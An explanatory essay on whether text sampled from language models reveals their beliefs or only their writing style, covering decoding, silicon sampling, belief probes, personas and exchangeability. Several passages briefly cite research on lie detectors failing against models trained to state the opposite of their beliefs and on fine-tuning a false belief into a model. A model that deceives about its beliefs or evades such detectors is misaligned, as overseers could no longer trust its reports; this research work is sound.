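# Does text sampled from a language model show what the model believes or only how it writes?

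## What does it mean to treat a language model's text as data?

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible word is to come next in a text. It writes by picking a word according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Most people read the results one at a time, as answers or drafts. A growing number of researchers and companies instead generate hundreds or thousands of texts from a single model, count what appears in them, and analyse the counts much as they would analyse interviews or measurements.

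The counts are easy to collect, and they come from a model trained on more text than anyone could read. But when a model writes that something happened, it may have learned in training that such things do happen, or it may be writing a kind of text that tends to include them. The counts would be the same in either case.

### From probabilities to text

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line cut into pieces, where the length of each piece is the probability of its token. The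 software adds the token to the text, and the network computes new scores.

A generation, or sample, is one text that a model produces in a fresh run from a given prompt. The output distribution is the set of probabilities that the model gives to every text it could produce, for fixed weights (the numbers set by training), a fixed prompt and fixed decoding settings (the rules for drawing tokens). Nobody can write this distribution out. Aboulalaâ counts roughly 10^470 possible texts of a hundred tokens for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Researchers therefore run the model many times and count how often it produces different outputs to learn what it tends to write.

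The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. Pretraining produces a base model, a predictor of text, by adjusting the weights to give as much probability as possible to the text in a huge corpus, which statisticians call maximum likelihood. Nothing in the procedure checks whether a sentence is true, so high probability means, in Aboulalaâ's words, "typical, not correct". Post-training then turns the predictor into an assistant, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer. In the standard formula, the ideal result multiplies the old probability of each text by exp(r/β), where r is the text's reward and β sets how strongly training keeps the new model close to the old one. Suppose a base model gives equal probability to a dull and a lively version of a story, and the lively one earns a reward higher by 0.85β. Since exp(0.85) is about 2.34, the even split becomes 70/30,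 though the model has learned nothing about the events in the story.

Decoding settings can change how often a model produces a given output without any further training. The best known is temperature, T, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose two tokens have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. At temperature 0.5 the power is 2, which gives 0.49 and 0.09; dividing each by their sum, 0.58, yields about 84% and 16%. At temperature 2 the split is about 60/40. The model's weights are the same at all three temperatures, so anyone who treats 70% as the model's opinion has to explain why 84% or 60% is not. Temperature 1 is special because it leaves the learned probabilities unchanged, and Aboulalaâ recommends using it when the aim is to study the model itself. It is therefore the right setting for finding out what the model writes, but using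 it doesn't settle whether that text expresses an opinion.

The effect of temperature is harder to predict for whole texts, because temperature acts on tokens rather than claims. Suppose "late" still has a total probability of 0.7, but spread over seven different opening words at 0.1 each, while "on time" has a single opening word at 0.3. At temperature 0.5, the late openings have a combined weight of 7 × 0.1² = 0.07, and the on-time opening has a weight of 0.3² = 0.09. The share of late texts therefore falls from 70% to about 44%, whereas in the two-token case the same temperature increased the majority's share.

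Another common setting, top-p, keeps only the most probable tokens, as many as it takes to reach a total probability of p. If p is 0.95 and two tokens have probabilities of 96% and 4%, the second is never sampled, so an option that never appears may still have some probability under the model. Researchers do not always know which settings they are sampling under. According to Aboulalaâ, the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google default to temperature 1, but the companies do not disclose the settings of their chat products, and several leading models no longer allow changes to the defaults. The Chinese company DeepSeek reports a temperature of 0.6 for its web interface, which would turn a 70/30 split into about 80/20.

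### Three uses of generated text

The most common practice is silicon sampling, which uses a language model in place of survey respondents. A researcher describes a person in the prompt, has the model answer a questionnaire as that person, and repeats this for many personas. Argyle and colleagues introduced the method in 2023. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), they gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, real backstories from the American National Election Study and obtained tetrachoric correlations (a measure of association for yes-or-no variables) of 0.90 to 0.94.

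Later results are mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a test on 57 surveys about personal-care products, in which simulated consumers reproduced people's rankings of what they would buy at about 90% of the reliability of the human answers. But in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), Smith and five colleagues at the Pew Research Center found that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Smith's *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) reports that they also exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

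Part of the disagreement may come from what researchers compare. Most studies compare one question at a time, but Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared whole respondents. They had six models simulate 100 people for each of several hundred demographic groups, with 100 questions per person, and measured how far the worst-covered human respondents were from the nearest synthetic one. A score of 1 means that the synthetic group comes as close as a second human sample would. On the World Values Survey, the models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A crude generator that draws each answer separately from the human frequencies scored 1.16, though it had access to the human answers and the models did not. Still, a synthetic population can match the human percentages on every question and contain few people whose full sets of answers resemble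 those of the real respondents.

A second group of researchers wants probabilities from language models. A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, such as smoking and lung cancer, with arrows for the dependencies between them and a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. Filling in the tables normally takes data or experts. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) instead asked models for the probabilities, such as the probability of lung cancer given that a person smokes. Across eighty published networks, every tested model that didn't use extended reasoning wrote probabilities in its answers that were closer to the published tables than a uniform guess was. The networks were public, so some may have been in the models' training data.

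Nafar and colleagues then use real observations to adjust the model's probabilities. A parameter α sets how many observations the model's estimate counts as. If α is 10, the model's estimate is 0.2, and 3 of 10 real cases are positive, the combined estimate is (2 + 3)/20, or 0.25.

They also tried ignoring the written number and using the probability of the answer token itself, such as "True". This did worse than random numbers, even though the same models gave informative probabilities when asked to write them down. The result matters for anyone who counts texts, because a researcher who collected thousands of one-word answers at temperature 1 and calculated the share that were "True" would get roughly the token probability.

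In the remaining case, the sampled texts are computer programs. *Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) starts from a plain-language description of a problem and has a language model write 1,024 statistical programs for it, each with its own assumptions and prediction. A program's prior probability, its weight before anyone looks at the data, is the probability that the language model writes it. Bayes' rule then multiplies this prior by how well the program accounts for the data. Programs with a higher prior already tend to appear more often in the sample, so in practice the method weights each sampled program only by how well it accounts for the data.

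One test problem was to predict whether it would rain the next day, given a record of 22 days, 8 of them rainy, including the last three. Of the 1,024 programs, 960 ran. Many treated the days as unrelated and put the chance of rain near 0.36, while others assumed that tomorrow resembles today and put it near 0.67. A flat average, which weights predictions only by how often the language model's programs made them, gave 0.573. The weighted average gave 0.793 because a single program that tracked dependence over several days fitted the data far better than the rest. Domke hypothesizes that the combined distribution is a good one. The method requires useful programs to appear often enough that the data can be used to identify them, but it doesn't require the language model to believe in the programs it writes most.

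### What does 70% measure?

In an invented example, a government has announced that a new railway will open on a set date some years from now. A researcher prompts a model 1,000 times to write a news report about the opening, and in 700 of the reports the line opens late. These reports are synthetic documents, texts of a familiar kind that a model has written on request. The researcher might conclude that the model thinks the railway will probably open late, and perhaps also that the railway probably will open late. Reaching that conclusion takes four steps, and each needs its own assumption.

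1. The texts. Each report must make a claim that a reader can code as late or on time. Some will give no date, and some will celebrate an opening that met a revised schedule. The figure of 700 assumes a rule for such cases and a coder who applied it consistently.
2. The output distribution for this prompt. The 700 reports estimate the probability that this model, under these settings, writes a report with a late opening. This assumes that every report came from a fresh run with nothing changed in between, and that the runs count as independent observations. If they do, 1,000 of them fix the share to within about three percentage points.
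3. The model's credence, meaning its degree of belief in the claim, expressed as a probability. Here the assumption is that the model, asked for a news report, writes "late" as often as it holds "late" to be probable.
4. The world. Even a genuine credence of 0.7 says something about the railway only if the model is well calibrated on such questions, that is, if things to which it gives 70% happen about 70% of the time.

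The least secure step is inferring the model's credence from its output distribution. Suppose that 40% of railways open late, and that a late opening gets 3.5 times as many news reports as a punctual one. Then 70% of the reports describe a delay (0.4 × 3.5 = 1.4, against 0.6). A model that had learned a corpus of these reports perfectly would write "late" 70% of the time, but might still answer 40% when asked directly what share of railways open late. Aboulalaâ writes that a token probability of 0.7 is "not a degree of belief in a proposition". Madden (2025), in *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents*, makes a similar point about simulated respondents, whose answers show what is plausible under the model and are not draws from a human population.

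Both arguments are compatible with the 70% carrying some information about belief. A system that has picked up facts about railways can predict text about them more easily, and some of those facts may well shape the reports. But the arguments do show that we can't infer the model's credence directly from the count.

Some users don't need to know the model's credence. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, separates forecasts, which predict an outcome that has not happened yet, from measurements, which need some existing thing to measure. Recht considers language models excellent at prediction and thinks the academic dispute is about measurement. If the share of late reports had matched the share of late openings across a few hundred past railways that the model could not have read about, a planner could use the 70% as a forecast for the next one without caring what the model believes.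 Someone who wants to know the model's own picture of the world would still need to establish its credence.

The 70% share of late openings has two rival explanations. It may reflect the model's credence, based on a belief-like state that guides its answers about the claim consistently across tasks, wordings and formats. Or it may reflect a stylistic prior, a tendency to produce certain content because it suits a genre, a tone or a trained house style, whatever the model's credence. News reports favor delays, for example, because a railway that opens on schedule is less newsworthy. If belief produces the 70%, internal planning memos sampled about the same line should show roughly the same share of late openings, whereas the share should change if news conventions produce it.

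Both the model's credence and the genre probably influence the reports. As a rough simplification, suppose a fraction w of the reports follow the model's credence c that the railway will open late, and the rest follow the genre, which on its own would make a fraction g of openings late. The observed share of late openings is then w × c + (1 − w) × g. A credence of 0.7 with no influence from genre gives 70%. A credence of 0.4 that governs 40% of the reports gives the same share if the genre makes 90% of openings late (0.16 + 0.54), as does a credence of 0.9 that governs half the reports if the genre is evenly split (0.45 + 0.25). The model's credence favors an on-time opening in the second case and strongly favors a late one in the third, and sampling another 9,000 reports from the same prompt would not help to tell the cases apart.

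## What would count as a belief that sampled text could reveal?

A count of late openings can reveal the model's credence only if the model has one. Researchers could define the model's belief as its probability of writing "late", but then the conventions of news writing would count as beliefs too. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose a more demanding standard. They look for a representation inside the model, meaning a pattern in the numbers that the network computes as it processes a sentence. Their four conditions are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to some degree, and the more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

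Researchers look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what a person believes don't work on a model. An economist can offer people bets or pay them for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money, and the money might not be an incentive even if it could. But researchers can read and change every number in the network. They often use a probe, a small separate program trained to tell true sentences from false ones using only those numbers. Suppose a model processes the sentence "The new line will open late" and a probe returns 0.4. Whether that 0.4 counts as a credence depends on the four conditions.

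### Four conditions, applied to the railway

Accuracy means that the probe's readings are mostly right on questions whose answers the model should know and researchers can check. The new line hasn't opened, so researchers have to test the probe on past lines that the training data covered. For credences, Herrmann and Levinstein require a strictly proper scoring rule, which means forecasters expect their best score only when they report what they think. The Brier score, for example, penalizes the squared distance between forecast and outcome. Someone with a credence of 0.4 expects a penalty of 0.24 for reporting 0.4 and 0.33 for reporting 0.7.

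Accuracy alone is not enough, because a probe can score well by detecting something other than truth. In a case Herrmann and Levinstein recount, probes classified common facts with over 80% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". A probe might also detect whether a claim is widely reported, which for settled facts is nearly the same as whether it is true. The difference matters a great deal for railways, because a line can open on time and get almost no coverage.

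Coherence means that the readings fit together. The numbers for "late" and "on time" should add up to one, "behind schedule" should get the same number as "late", and "late and over budget" should get no more than "late" alone. A collection of news reports meets part of this condition automatically, because 70% and 30% add up to 100% whatever produced them. Probes can also meet part of it without tracking which sentences are true. Burns and colleagues had trained probes to give a sentence and its negation confident numbers that add up to one, without labels showing which was true. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the method in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* and found accuracy between 50% and 57%, where 50% is chance. Most of the probes had instead learned which sentences contained a negation.

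Uniformity means that one way of reading the model works across subjects. A probe trained on capital cities should also give usable numbers for railways, because nobody can train a probe on the right answers about lines that haven't opened. The evidence is mixed. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, review work suggesting that large models represent truth along a single direction in the space of their internal numbers, and later work that found two directions, one of which depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative. They see no consensus on whether such models have beliefs.

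Use means that the model draws on the representation when it produces text. Researchers could alter the model's internal numbers until the probe shows "the line will open late" as nearly certain, then check whether the model's travel advice, planning memos and direct answers change. If only the probe's reading changes, the probe has found something that the model doesn't use.

But a model can use a belief without stating it. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs would help both a system that aims to tell the truth and one that aims to deceive, though the two would write very different things. A model writing news could likewise combine a credence of 0.4 with what it has learned about newspapers and write "late" in 70% of its reports. That credence could meet all four conditions, and counting the reports would still give the wrong value for it.

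### A stable picture or loose tendencies?

Some researchers deny that language models have beliefs. Bender and colleagues called the models "stochastic parrots", saying that they stitch together word sequences without any model of the world, and Shanahan argued that a system that only predicts words can't be sensitive to whether they are true. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that both arguments rest on confusing a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about returns and still need beliefs about companies to earn them. Similarly, keeping track of what is true could be a good way to predict words.

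The reply shows only that beliefs are possible. Levinstein and Herrmann note that accurate beliefs bring little advantage in some settings, and that having no beliefs can be better in others. They conclude that whether language models have beliefs is "largely an empirical matter".

The best evidence that capable models have a stable picture of the world comes from Smolin and Wilder's *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026). They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game of hidden roles, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case they collected 16 outputs, some probability judgments and the rest decisions. They then tested whether a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16. In their statistical model, a higher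 number always makes the corresponding decision more likely, so the number can't encode arbitrary behavior.

For the most capable models, an observer who inferred the number from some of the outputs could rank cases correctly on the others about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The inference also carried over to new ways of posing a decision. Acting whenever the probability exceeds one third is equivalent to taking a bet that wins two points or loses one, and to treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm. In the best models, results from two of these versions predicted behavior in the third. A single probability that the model stated when asked captured over 90% of the predictive power of all the other outputs together.

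This is good evidence that there is something for text to reveal, but much weaker evidence that a news report reveals it, since all 16 outputs were judgments or decisions about the case and none was a document in someone else's voice. Even the decisions didn't occur at rates that matched the credence. Smolin and Wilder found that stronger models come closer to acting on a threshold, taking an action nearly every time their credence is above some level and almost never when it is below. If such a model had a credence of 0.6 in a late opening and were asked 1,000 times which outcome is more likely, it might answer "late" almost every time.

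The credence can also differ between runs. In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case five times and sampled several stated probabilities after each piece of reasoning. Roughly half of the variation in the probabilities for a case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. If a model reasons before it writes, 1,000 reports may reflect many somewhat different credences from the same weights.

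On a more skeptical view, models have only loose tendencies that resemble beliefs. Friedman and Duede discuss two possibilities that probes would struggle to rule out. One is acceptance, in which a system acts on a claim without believing it, as a planner might base a timetable on the official opening date while doubting it. Acceptance changes with the practical stakes, whereas belief should respond to evidence. The other is fragmentation, in which different contexts bring out different beliefs. A model might expect delays when it writes news and no delays when it writes timetables, with no further fact about which it really expects. If so, the 70% would be a real finding about one fragment, and it would be a mistake to ask for the model's overall credence.

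One reply is that this view sets the bar for belief too high. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, systems that use a language model to plan and act, can have beliefs on a wide range of philosophical accounts. Some of these accounts require only the right dispositions to behave and reason. The paper allows that accounts requiring a humanlike internal organization may exclude language agents. People are not perfectly coherent either, and Smolin and Wilder found that coherence improves with capability. Their weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the same decision was presented as a bet, an effect largely absent from the strongest. Looseness therefore seems to vary between models, at least for decisions. Whether the strongest models are equally consistent across genres, which is what matters for the railway, is a separate question.

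### The model's view or a character's?

A model with a stable picture of the world may still write text that reflects the view of some other person or character. On the simulator view, which dates from at least 2022, a language model is like an author who can write as many characters, and a text shows what a character would write. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give a current version in *The Persona Selection Model*. In pretraining, a model learns to simulate the people and characters in its corpus, because predicting someone's next words requires some grasp of what that person knows and wants. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. Marks and colleagues think it is sensible to attribute beliefs to the characters but more problematic to attribute them to the language model itself.

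They give the example of a character in a story who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may know better and want the character to be wrong, or may believe it too. Late openings in sampled news reports can be read in the same two ways.

An experiment on role-play supports this separation. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin. They then used probes to measure how the models represented the truth of false claims that the figure would have accepted, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light. Prompting a model to play the part changed its answers but had little effect on these representations. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model on 300 in-character answers moved them by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones. When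 challenged, the fine-tuned model maintained such claims only 14% of the time.

Prompting the model to role-play still affected its representations. For all 15 historical characters, the probes scored falsehoods that the character would have accepted as less false than comparable ones that the character would have rejected. More thorough character training shifted the representations further, by 0.12, and the model then defended the claims 62% of the time. So a character's view can become the model's own to some extent, but a short instruction to write as a reporter is much closer to the prompted role-play than to the training.

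These results also count against the most extreme version of the simulator view. If a model plays Darwin while its internal representation of the aether barely changes, it has something like a view of its own, separate from the character's. It is less clear how far to trust the probes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes on 8,916 answers from models playing people with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and found that many of the probes failed. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to state the opposite of what they believed. Detectors that relied on internal numbers or token probabilities did much worse on these models than on ordinary prompted lying, and Cooney concluded that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

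Another objection is that post-training may fuse the model, as author, with the main character it writes. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests this on a model made by Alibaba. The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 20,000 documents saying that Qwen3 holds a certain false belief, then asked it about the subject. If the model merely predicts its character, it should repeat the error when told that it is Qwen3 and answer correctly when told that it is Claude, another company's assistant. Qwen3-32B did this to a moderate degree for harmless errors and much less for dangerous ones, such as the conditions under which a toxic gas can form. When the researchers only put the documents in the prompt, without fine-tuning, it didn't adopt the false belief. They concluded that the model is mostly well described as simply being Qwen3.

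If they are right, a direct answer from the Assistant is reasonable evidence of what the model believes. But a news report is different, because the prompt asks the Assistant to write as someone else. The simulator view is therefore most persuasive for text like that in the railway example, even if it exaggerates the distance between a model and its default character.

### Is generated text testimony?

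When a reporter writes that a line opened late, readers have reason to believe it without studying the reporter's brain, because the reporter has made an assertion, can answer questions about it and will lose credibility if it is false. TsviBT (2025), in *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, argues that text from a language model lacks these grounds for belief. A generated sentence is "said by no one, to no one, for no reason", so nobody stakes a reputation on it or can explain under questioning how they came to think it. In the discussion below the essay, TsviBT concedes that models may have some mental states, including ones for facts such as the capital of Iraq, but holds that they lack the deeper ones that matter most in communication.

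One commenter replied with two imaginary posts. The first contains a 2,000-digit counterexample to the Collatz conjecture, the claim that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it's even and tripling it and adding one when it's odd. Anyone could check the counterexample, so it would be just as valuable if a machine had produced it. The second is a collection of Vietnam veterans' accounts of human rights abuses, which would be worthless if a language model had written them, because their value depends on someone having been there.

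As accounts of an opening, the 700 late reports are like the fake veterans' stories. No reporter stood on the platform, so generating more reports doesn't add a witness. But the number of late reports could still be evidence of what the model believes, in the way that the height of the liquid in a thermometer is evidence of the temperature. People can read a thermometer because someone has established how the height depends on the temperature. TsviBT's argument does rule out moving straight from the statement to the belief, as a listener usually can with a sincere human speaker. With generated text, researchers have to measure how the frequency of a statement depends on the model's credence, and they have no reason to assume that the two are equal.

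### Why a perfect predictor would still write "late" too often

They would differ even for an ideal model writing as an honest reporter. Suppose a model predicts newspapers perfectly and its credence in a late opening is c. A newspaper reports the opening with probability r₁ if the line opens late and r₂ if it opens on time. The newspaper chooses which openings to cover, but every report is true.

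A late opening that makes the news then has probability c·r₁, and a punctual one has probability (1 − c)·r₂. The share s of reports that say "late" is therefore

s = c·r₁ / (c·r₁ + (1 − c)·r₂).

With c = 0.4, r₁ = 0.7 and r₂ = 0.2, the formula, which is Bayes' rule, gives 0.28/0.40, or 70%, as in the earlier example. The share is the probability that the line opened late given that a newspaper reported the opening, while the credence is the probability that it will open late, whether or not anyone reports it. When a prompt requests a news report, the share is the relevant probability, so the model makes no mistake when it writes "late" 70% of the time. A better predictor of newspapers would get closer to that figure.

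Dividing the share of late reports by the share of punctual ones makes the formula simpler:

s / (1 − s) = (r₁ / r₂) × c / (1 − c).

The odds of "late" in the reports equal the model's odds of a late opening multiplied by the ratio of the two reporting rates. Here the ratio is 3.5, which turns odds of 2 to 3 into odds of 7 to 3. If newspapers covered every opening, the ratio would be 1 and the share of reports saying "late" would equal the model's credence. For any other ratio, the two differ unless the model is certain.

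Someone who has only the reports knows s and wants c, but the equation contains a second unknown, the ratio. A share of 70% is compatible with very different credences:

| Reporting rate for late openings, relative to punctual ones | Credence that gives 70% "late" |
|---|---|
| 0.5 times | 82% |
| Equal | 70% |
| 2 times | 54% |
| 3.5 times | 40% |
| 9 times | 21% |

For any credence strictly between 0 and 1, some ratio gives exactly 70%.

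A researcher who knows the reporting rates can recover the credence. To estimate those rates, the researcher could take a list of past openings, search newspaper archives and calculate how often late and punctual ones received coverage. This would be enough if the model predicted those newspapers perfectly. But a real model may have learned different rates from its corpus, and post-training may have changed them again by rewarding livelier stories, so the researcher needs the ratio of the two rates implicit in the model's own writing.

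Comparing the model's credences about two railways takes less information, because the ratio doesn't have to be known if it is the same for both. Suppose the model writes "late" in 70% of reports about one line and 90% of reports about another. Its credences are 40% and 72% if the ratio is 3.5, and 70% and 90% if the ratio is 1. Its credence is higher for the second line whatever the shared ratio. But the ratios may differ, because newspapers might cover a famous line whether or not it is punctual, and a minor one mainly when something goes wrong. The model could then write "late" less often about the line it considers more likely to be late. For example, if the ratio is 1 for the famous line and 3.5 for the minor one, "late" shares of 60% and 70% correspond to credences of 60% and 40%.

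## Are repeated generations under one prompt independent observations?

The claim that 1,000 reports are enough to estimate the share of late openings to within about three percentage points depends on the reports being independent observations. They are independent only as draws from the model's output distribution for one prompt, not as observations of railways or of a population of reporters.

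### Independent draws from one distribution

Two events are independent if learning about one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. Each fresh run starts again from the prompt with new random numbers and uses nothing from earlier reports. Someone who knows the weights, prompt and settings therefore learns nothing about the second report by reading the first. Statisticians call this conditional independence, because it holds once those three are fixed. If the model writes "late" with probability p, the chance that two reports say "late" and a third says "on time", in that order, is p × p × (1 − p).

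In practice, the conditions assumed to be fixed can change. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that companies update models without notice and that chat products may carry memory from one conversation to the next. If an update halfway through the railway experiment raised p from 0.6 to 0.8, the researcher would still expect about 700 late reports, but the resulting 70% rate would not be accurate for either version of the model.

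With p constant, the standard error of the share is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 0.0145, and the 95% interval runs from 0.67 to 0.73. This is an interval for p, the model's probability of writing "late" in answer to this prompt. If the researcher repeated the sampling many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain p.

A procedure's estimand is the quantity it estimates. *Measured or Real?* (2026) defines the estimand for measurements of models by first naming a unit, the thing measured, and a replicate, one instance of the randomness that researchers average over. In the railway example, the prompt is the unit and each run is a replicate, so more runs can only bring the share closer to the prompt's average. Some measurements have no such randomness. At temperature 0, for example, the railway prompt might return the same report 1,000 times. The formula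 would then give a standard error of zero, though the researcher would have only one distinct report.

Ten thousand runs would narrow the interval to between 0.691 and 0.709, and 100,000 runs to between 0.697 and 0.703. If the model's credence is 0.4, as it was for the perfect predictor of newspapers, all these intervals exclude it. The expected squared distance between the share and the credence is then 0.3² + 0.21/n, where n is the number of runs. The first term is 0.09 for any number of runs, while the second falls from 0.021 at ten runs to 0.0002 at 1,000.

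Repeated generations from one model shouldn't be treated as independent observations of people or railways. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) accepts that fresh runs may be conditionally independent draws from a model's output distribution, but counts it as an error to analyse 1,000 of them as 1,000 participants. All the runs share one set of weights. If the training corpus contained too many stories about failed railways, every report comes from a model with that bias, whereas the mistakes of 1,000 separate people would partly cancel out. Lin cites Aher and colleagues, who tried to reproduce the wisdom of crowds, in which the average of many people's guesses beats most individual guesses. The simulated crowd failed because its members didn't make independent errors.

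Some researchers don't treat even generations from one prompt as independent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of misbehaviour in fine-tuned models, counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all their generations as a single cluster because the generations share the prompt's topic and difficulty. This is compatible with generations being independent given the prompt, because the study's conclusions are meant to extend beyond the prompts it used. Suppose half of all reasonable railway prompts produce 90% late reports and half produce 50%. If someone picks a prompt at random and runs it twice, the probability of two late reports is ½(0.81 + 0.25) = 0.53, compared with 0.49 for independent draws from the overall 70%. Running the chosen prompt 1,000 times would establish whether its own share is 90% or 50%, but would provide almost no information about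 the average across prompts.

Treating such runs as independent shrinks the estimate's standard error without changing the estimate itself, so the mistake is hard to notice. Lin calls this pseudoreplication and compares it to an experiment in which one participant reads 40 sentences, which gives 40 observations but only one participant. Whether this matters depends on the quantity being estimated. If that is only p, 1,000 runs do count as 1,000 observations.

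### De Finetti's theorem and the hidden coin

Observations can be dependent and still have a simple structure. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone picks a coin without looking and flips it repeatedly. The flips are independent given the coin, but not for a person who doesn't know which coin it is. For that person, the first flip has a 50% chance of heads, but after one head the chance of another is 82%, because the coin is now more likely to be the 90% one.

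The order of the results still doesn't affect their probability. Two heads and a tail have probability ½(0.9² × 0.1) + ½(0.1² × 0.9) = 0.045, wherever the tail falls. Statisticians call observations exchangeable when their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable observations can be correlated, as Zhang, McCoy and colleagues point out in *Deep de Finetti* (2023).

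The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that every infinite exchangeable sequence has the structure of the bag. For any such sequence there is a latent parameter θ, with a probability distribution π, such that

P(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∫ p(y₁ | θ) × … × p(yₙ | θ) π(θ) dθ.

Here θ corresponds to the coin, and π describes the contents of the bag. For yes-or-no observations, θ is the long-run share of "yes".

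This does not require a physical coin. Ye and Namkoong (2024) stress in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts* that θ depends only on the observations, so anyone who could see the whole infinite sequence would know θ. Uncertainty about θ is therefore the same as uncertainty about observations that haven't been made yet.

The theorem appeals to people who study language models. A model has no explicit parameter for how often railways open late, but if its predictions for a long series of openings were exchangeable, it would predict exactly as though it held a belief π about that frequency and updated it by Bayes' rule. This is the formal version of the claim that a model's text comes from an underlying world model.

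The theorem doesn't imply that any part of the network stores π. Zhang and colleagues tested whether a network represents a similar latent parameter. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10,000 artificial documents whose words came in random order from a mixture of five topics. A probe on the network's internal numbers identified a document's main topic 70.5% to 82.8% of the time, depending on how evenly the topics were mixed. A standard statistical topic model, which had the right structure built in, was right 79.6% to 87% of the time. So a network that only learns to predict words can come to represent the latent parameter, at least when the data are exchangeable.

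Ordinary text is not exchangeable, because a sentence stops making sense when its words are shuffled. Whole documents or the answers of unrelated respondents are better candidates for exchangeability, but the probability a model gives them may still depend on their order. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) calls a transformer "in-context exchangeable" if the probability it gives to a sequence doesn't depend on the order of the items, and notes that de Finetti's representation applies only to such a model.

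The 1,000 fresh railway reports satisfy the condition automatically because they are independent draws with a fixed probability p, set by the model's output distribution. But the theorem doesn't help here, because θ is p itself and π puts all its weight on p. Any belief about how often railways open late could show up in the spread of π only if the model had to predict one opening after reading about others.

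### What a chain can show

Suppose two models are asked about ten planned transit lines, and each writes "late" in 70% of its reports about any one line. Suppose also that genre has no effect on the reports and both models write exactly what they believe. The first model is sure that each line has an independent 70% chance of opening late. The second believes there is a 70% chance that all ten lines will be late and a 30% chance that none will. A researcher could not distinguish the two models by sampling reports about single lines in fresh runs, however many they collected.

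A chain of reports would distinguish the two models. The researcher asks each model about the first line, leaves its report in the context, asks about the second, and continues to the tenth. The first model's chains have about seven late lines each. The second model's chains have ten late lines 70% of the time and none the rest of the time.

The second model has epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about θ that more information could remove. The first has only aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness that remains for someone who already knows θ. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) show in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* that chains can identify a model's distribution over θ but one-step draws can't. One-step draws give only the average of θ. Pairs of items from the same chain also give the average of θ², and subtracting the squared average of θ from this gives the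 variance. For the bag of two coins, the probability of two heads in a row is 0.41. Subtracting 0.5² gives a variance of 0.16 and so a standard deviation of 0.4, which matches the distance of each coin's probability of heads from the average of 0.5.

*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which the two kinds of uncertainty led a model to respond differently to an earlier answer. The model had about 100 million parameters and was trained on artificial yes-or-no questions. Some questions had an answer that was chosen at random once and then stayed the same, while others got a new random answer every time they appeared. When the prompt already contained an answer to the question, the model shifted toward it if the question had a fixed answer, but kept its prediction if the answer was random each time.

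The model did this whether or not the answer it read was correct, which is a problem for chains because the earlier answers are the model's own. The items in a chain may also agree for stylistic reasons. Lin argues that if superficial features of the prompt determined the first reply, later consistency is a property of the discourse and not evidence of anything deeper. A model might make all ten lines late because articles in a series are conventionally consistent with each other, but the pattern would look like epistemic uncertainty about the building programme.

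### The martingale property

A chain adds no new facts about railways, since the model wrote all of it. A coherent predictor may change its prediction after each item it generates, but the changes must average out to zero. Falck and colleagues call this the martingale property. For any observations z₁ to zₙ and any number of steps k,

p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | z₁, …, zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | z₁, …, zₙ).

In words, the model's forecast for the next item equals its forecast for a later item, averaged over everything it might generate in between.

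A coin has landed heads 7 times in 10 flips. A Bayesian who began by treating all values of θ, the coin's probability of heads, as equally likely puts the chance of heads on the next flip at (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 2/3. If this person then imagines one more flip, an imagined head moves the forecast to 9/13 and an imagined tail moves it to 8/13. The average is 2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 26/39 = 2/3, so imagining the flip doesn't change the forecast on average.

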